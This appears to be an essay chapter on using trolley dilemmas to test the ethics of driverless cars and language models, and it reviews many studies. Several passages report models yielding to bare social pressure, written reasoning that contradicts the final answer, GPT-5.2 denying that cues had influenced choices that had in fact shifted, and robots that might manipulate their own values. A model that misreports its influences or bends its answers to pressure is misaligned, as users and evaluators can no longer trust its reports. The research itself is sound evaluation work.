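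Trolley cases also appear in marketing. Kelling (2026), in *Your AI is Planning To Kill You*, uses one to promote Kai 1.9, a model from his company Hanzo AI, which he says enforces "deterministic safety". A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. Determinism is useful, but it doesn't ensure good choices, since a program that always steered towards the larger group would also be deterministic.

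### LaCroix's objection

LaCroix argues that using dilemmas as benchmarks is a category mistake. A benchmark consists of a dataset and a measure of performance on it. For a program that recognises photographs, the dataset contains the correct labels, so a score of 85% means that the program labelled 85% of the photographs correctly. When researchers turn the Moral Machine into a benchmark, the dataset contains respondents' choices, so the same score means only that the program agreed with respondents 85% of the time.

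Philosophers use dilemmas to investigate why people react differently to different cases. Foot compared the tram driver with the judge who could frame an innocent man for this reason. On LaCroix's reading, the result of such a comparison is a conditional: if your intuitions are roughly these, then this distinction explains them. Someone who would willingly frame the innocent man doesn't share those intuitions, so he and Foot don't refute each other. LaCroix concludes that dilemmas have "no right answer by design", so they cannot supply correct answers to score a machine against.

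LaCroix compares trolley cases with Edmund Gettier's 1963 cases, in which someone has a justified true belief but does not seem to *know* it. Most philosophers concluded from Gettier's cases that knowledge must be more than justified true belief. LaCroix replies that we learn more about philosophers than about knowledge from these cases, because they convince only people who share the intuition that the believer lacks knowledge.

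This claim is stronger than LaCroix's argument needs. Thomson thought some of her cases, including the surgeon's, had right answers. To show that the usual benchmarks fail, LaCroix needs only to claim that people have not agreed on the answers to the cases in them. That is plainly true of the switch and the footbridge, and it allows for tests built from cases on which people do agree.

LaCroix allows that a moral theory shown to be correct would supply the missing answers. Until then, he worries about a benchmark becoming standard, because companies have a commercial reason to want a test that lets them call a car ethical, and researchers who use the test every day may forget that it measures agreement with a group of people.

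Nallur says engineers need some objective way to evaluate what they build, and he expects them to keep using dilemmas until somebody proposes an alternative. The lack of a better test does not change what dilemmas measure, but they are good for finding bugs. Nallur describes a robot whose designers turned Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics into penalties of different sizes. A single typing error could have reversed the robot's priorities. Testing the robot on a case where the designers know what it is supposed to do would expose the error, whether or not the laws are any good.

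In "Cake or Death", one of the four standard dilemmas on Nallur's list, a robot has to choose between baking a cake and killing someone. The case is useful because the answer is obvious and a badly designed robot can still get it wrong. For example, a robot that learns its values while operating may manipulate them to avoid a difficult choice.

### The house that would not evacuate

Verifying a system means showing that it meets its requirements, which is difficult if nobody can say what the correct output is. One response is to ask the people concerned for their values, write those values explicitly into the system and have those people approve the result. Dennis and Fisher (2024) explain in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* why they stopped believing this was enough.

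They had built a program for a smart home that followed the doctrine of double effect. In their example, the house is on fire at night. The program can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. The lights being on has a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people being safe has a value of +10. People will leave the house only if they can see.

Getting everybody out of the burning house scores +10 and using electricity for the lights scores −1, so the program should obviously turn on the lights and evacuate, for a total of 9. But the doctrine forbids using something bad as a means to something good, and the program tested for this by checking what would happen without the bad thing. Without the lights, nobody could see to leave, so nobody would be safe. The program therefore classified the electricity use as a means to safety, ruled the plan out and left everybody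 in the house.

Each line of the model looks sensible, and many people would have approved it. Dennis and her colleagues could not at first agree on how to repair it. She and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, which makes it a side effect, so the program allows the evacuation. The repair is reasonable, but it uncomfortably resembles the potholers' excuse for using the dynamite.

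Dennis and Fisher propose checking two kinds of property, one of which is whether a program follows its ethical theory. They tested a robot that ranked its possible tasks by Asimov's laws, which require it to protect humans, then to obey them, then to protect itself. They used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a system, to cover all the ways two or three tasks could compare under each law. The check confirmed that the robot broke the third law only when every other task broke the first or second. This proof about the program doesn't show whether Asimov's laws are good ones.

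The other kind of property concerns whether the designers chose the right rules. To check this, Dennis and Fisher use scenarios with a known answer, which people can accept without settling a dispute in moral philosophy. The house should attempt an evacuation in any fire, by day or night. An uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing should land on an empty public road only if no empty field is available.

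These checks work best on systems with explicit rules, but even then they can be slow. Nallur reports that checking four properties of the aircraft took four days. With a neural network, engineers usually have to test a sample of cases and hope the system behaves similarly in the rest.

### Agreement with respondents

Most trolley tests now involve language models, because researchers can easily ask a model the same question thousands of times. Many of these tests still measure how closely the model's answers match people's.

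The largest comes from Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*. He gave up to 10,000 Moral Machine scenarios to 75 model configurations, ranging from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters. For each one he calculated the same nine preferences that Awad and colleagues had calculated for people, such as the preference for sparing the young. He then measured how far the model's nine numbers, m, were from the human ones, h:

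D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Larger models were closer to people. On average, D was proportional to S^(−0.10), where S is the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in size therefore lowers D by about 21%, and halving D takes a model about a thousand times larger. Size explained half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to people, especially the small ones.

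Takemoto describes this as the emergence of "more reliable moral judgment", but cautions that D measures closeness to average preferences and not to any universal standard. A model that ignored age completely and matched respondents on everything else would have a distance of 0.49, because the human preference for the young is 0.49. A model that copied this preference would look better, even though German law requires driverless cars to ignore age. A model can also reduce D by favouring executives over homeless people.

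Other comparisons found larger mismatches. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) found a pronounced mismatch between GPT's decisions and people's in trolley cases and similar dilemmas. Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues gave the switch, loop and footbridge cases to three open-source models. They report that Mistral tended to "over-intervene", Qwen intervened less and LLaMA was in between. The term "over-intervene" makes sense only if the survey has already established how often one *should* intervene.

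In a study published in 2025, Zhijing Jin and colleagues translated Moral Machine dilemmas into more than 100 languages and tested 19 models on them. The Foster School of Business's *Can You Trust AI with Life and Death Decisions?* reports that the models' responses do not necessarily align with people's. The degree of alignment varied considerably by language.

It is hard to know what a good result would have been. To match the Moral Machine's respondents in both Japan and Colombia, a model would have to judge the same crash differently in Japanese and Spanish. Giving one verdict in every language would be more consistent, but the model would then disagree with respondents in at least one of those countries.

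### Tests that need no answer key

Comparing a machine's choices with each other, or with something the machine or its maker has said, can be informative even if nobody knows whether the car should swerve.

| Test | What the tester compares | A car that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choices in one crash, described in two ways | Rejects swerving and also rejects staying on course |
| Irrelevant detail | Choices in two crashes that differ only in something trivial | Swerves only if the pedestrians are left-handed |
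| Stated policy | Choices and the rule the maker announced | Uses age after the maker ruled it out |
| Stated reasons | Choices and the explanations given for them | Says that only numbers matter, then saves the smaller group |

A machine could pass all of these tests and still behave terribly. For example, a car would pass if it always hit the larger group, its brochure disclosed this, and it explained its decisions clearly. But failing a test is a problem on almost any moral theory, so supporters of reward A and reward B can accept the same tests.

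### The same crash in different words

In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When a rule conflicted with the greater good, the models were less likely than people to choose to act. Psychologists call this omission bias. It is not obviously a mistake, since Foot, and Thomson in her later work, would sometimes have refused to act too.

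A second experiment, with 474 people, found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, while people did not. This bias is harder to defend than the first, because a model that has it might say no when asked whether the car should swerve and no again when asked whether it should stay on course. The car has to do one or the other, so at least one of the answers must be wrong, and the tester does not need to know which. By comparing models before and after fine-tuning, Cheung and her colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant.

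Confidence is harder to test. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes a study in which leading language models chose between patients who needed the same organ. The models prioritized different attributes than people did and showed little of the indecision people express over hard choices. The researchers considered this confidence unwarranted.

Some newer systems, called decision models, return a choice with a probability instead of a written answer. Landes (2026), in *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem*, put the trolley problem to 14 of them in 5,240 different setups. A weather forecaster's probabilities can be checked by counting how often it rains on the days she gives a 70% chance of rain. This check doesn't work for the trolley problem, because nobody can count how often swerving was right when a model gave it a probability of 70%.

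A tester can still check whether the probability moves in a sensible direction. If a sixth person steps into the road ahead, the probability of swerving should not fall. The extra person is a reason to swerve under both reward A and reward B. Even Taurek, who would toss a coin to decide between saving one person and saving five, would not think that a sixth person makes the group less worth saving.

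All these models only answered questions, just as some of the students only read about the mice. A language model that controls a vehicle or a hospital's software might act differently from how it answers, and we couldn't tell that from its answers, even if they were consistent.

### Pushing a model in both directions

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily context changes a model's choices. The researchers asked models from five families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two groups to save from death. Each group had one to ten members, and the groups differed in gender, age, wealth, nationality or handedness. The researchers then added a short cue in favour of one group, such as "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the group's name, and in a separate run used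 the same cue in favour of the other group.

The cues shifted the models' choices by 15 percentage points on average. Repeating the question without a cue shifted them by only 1.1 points, so chance cannot explain the difference. Of the statistically significant shifts, 17.7% went against the cue. In one case, DeepSeek had to choose between saving five young people and saving six old people. Without a cue, it saved the larger group, the old. When the cue favoured the old, DeepSeek saved the young in six trials out of eight.

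Flipping the cue lets the tester check whether equal pressure in opposite directions has equal effects. If the cue pointed in only one direction, a critic could say that the model had simply been persuaded to do the right thing. The effects were often unequal. Among comparisons in which the model showed no preference between the groups without a cue, 44% were significantly easier to push one way than the other, a bias that a test without cues would have missed.

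Some asymmetries may be desirable. As Blandfort and colleagues point out, a model that resists pressure to discriminate but gives in to pressure against discrimination may be better than one that gives in equally to both. At least one cue was also arguably relevant. It consisted of three worked examples in which the favoured group was saved despite being smaller, and a model could reasonably take these as instructions. Reasoning before answering made the models much less sensitive to cues such as the user's wishes, but more than three times as sensitive to the examples.

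Shaw and colleagues ran a cleaner test of irrelevant detail in a 2026 study, which Zhu and Lazar cite. Adding incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. Deciding which details are incidental is itself a moral judgment, but people agree on it much more readily than they agree about the footbridge.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tried to separate good persuasion from bad. They gave nine models, most of them older ones such as GPT-4o, factual questions and everyday moral questions from a benchmark with labelled answers. They then told the models that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without giving any reason. On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers when pushed toward the right one, and abandoned 32% of their right answers when pushed toward a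 wrong one. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot tell helpful moral pressure from harmful.

The data may not support that conclusion. Before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the labels only 50.3% of the time, about what guessing between two options would produce. In both conditions, the hint contradicts the model's first answer. If the first answers are unrelated to the labels, sorting them into "right" and "wrong" amounts to sorting them at random, and the models should change their answers equally often in both groups, whatever they understand about morality. GPT-4o's chance-level performance on everyday moral questions is also surprising, and it raises doubts about the reworked questions or their labels.

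Even without the labels, the experiment shows that a bare appeal to authority or popularity changed more than a third of the models' moral answers on average, with large differences between models. GPT-4o abandoned about 13% of the answers labelled right, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68%. Telling the models to judge independently of any consensus reduced the average from 37% to 16%. Asking them to reason step by step raised it to 51%.

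### Checking a policy

A trolley case can have a correct answer in the ordinary engineering sense if the machine's maker or the law has set a rule for what it should do. To test a car against the German rule on personal characteristics, an engineer could simulate 1,000 unavoidable crashes, then rerun each one with the ages of the people at risk swapped. The car's choice should never change. The engineer can run this test without deciding whether the rule is a good one. She must also check for substitutes for age, such as a slow walk or a walking frame, which could still affect the car's choice even if it doesn't estimate anyone's age.

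A well-known 2025 study of how language models trade lives is most useful as a test of whether a model behaves as promised. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, including different numbers of lives saved in different countries. They fitted a utility to each outcome and found that larger models had more coherent preferences. They also calculated exchange rates between groups and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If that is right, anyone who promised that the model treats nationalities equally has broken that promise, whichever moral theory is true.

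The rates come from a curve. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving N people is:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

Here ln N is the natural logarithm of N, a measures how much the number of people matters, and b differs between countries. The exchange rate between countries is sensitive to a. Suppose, as an invented example, that b is 0.46 higher for Japan than for the United States, and a is 0.2 for both. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, saving ten Americans instead of one adds 0.2 × 2.3 = 0.46, which cancels the difference in b and makes the exchange rate ten to one. If a were 1, the same difference would give a rate of only about 1.6 to one.

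A slight preference between countries can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate if the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices. If each utility also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the model in the example would choose one Japanese person over one American only about 63% of the time. Ignoring the difference between one life and ten is a serious fault, but it is a different fault from a strong bias against Americans.

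Critics also objected to the forced choice. Later in 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that results like these depend heavily on the format of the question, and that GPT-4o looks much more even-handed when it can give a neutral answer. Bigman and Gray had made almost the same objection to the Moral Machine. When a machine has to choose, it still matters whether it uses nationality to break the tie. But the results of Blandfort and colleagues, who included Americans and Nigerians among their groups, suggest that one sentence of context can change such a choice, which would make a single exchange rate a poor summary of what the model would do.

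### Reasons and choices

Testers can also compare a model's choice with its written explanation. Kasat and colleagues collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem. They had a judge model classify the reasoning by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment at stage 1 to universal principles at stage 6. About 86% of the answers fell in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people.

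Most models' choices broadly matched the sophistication of their reasoning. In a few, including Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-120B, the explanation appealed to high principles but the choice fitted a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues treat this as a logical inconsistency, which seems too strong. People at different stages can make the same choice for different reasons, so turning the trolley does not by itself belong to any stage. A model would clearly contradict itself if it said that only the number of deaths matters and then left the trolley heading for the five.

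Kim and Flanigan found some contradictions of this more direct kind. They examined 500 cases in which a model reasoned step by step and then followed a misleading hint. The written reasoning had reached the opposite answer in about 35% of cases on factual questions and 16% on moral questions. In most of the other moral cases, the hint had affected the reasoning itself, which shows that a model can pass this test by adjusting its reasons to fit its answer.

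Models can also be wrong about what influenced them. Blandfort and colleagues asked some of the models they tested, after each choice, whether the question had contained anything meant to sway them and whether it had worked. In 83% of the cases on the life-saving task where a cue had backfired, GPT-5.2 correctly identified the cue but said it had made no difference. DeepSeek had few such cases, and in nearly all of them it said the cue had affected its choice. Some of GPT-5.2's denials must be false, because its choices had shifted overall, but not all of them are, since a cue that changes 15 choices in 100 leaves the other 85 unchanged.

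Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic about models' reasoning, but their evidence concerns a different ability, that of identifying considerations. They compared scoring rubrics written by human experts and by models for the 100 dilemmas where the experts seemed most likely to have noticed things that models missed. The models' rubrics contained 5,748 considerations missing from the experts' rubrics, which contained 2,542 that the models had missed. These counts call for some caution because GPT-5.4, which performed best of the 11 models, also helped decide which considerations were unique. Still, the models clearly identified many considerations. Zhu and Lazar accept that this does not settle whether a model's judgments depend on the right reasons.

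A tester can investigate that by changing the details of the crash. If a model's explanation for swerving is that five people are ahead, she can move four of them to the pavement and run the case again. If the model still chooses to swerve into the person at the side, the number of people was at most part of the reason. If the explanation is that age played no part, she can swap the ages. The same method works on the decision models that Landes tested, which give no reasons. By changing one feature at a time, she can find out which features affect their choices and show those features to the people who will have to share a road with them.
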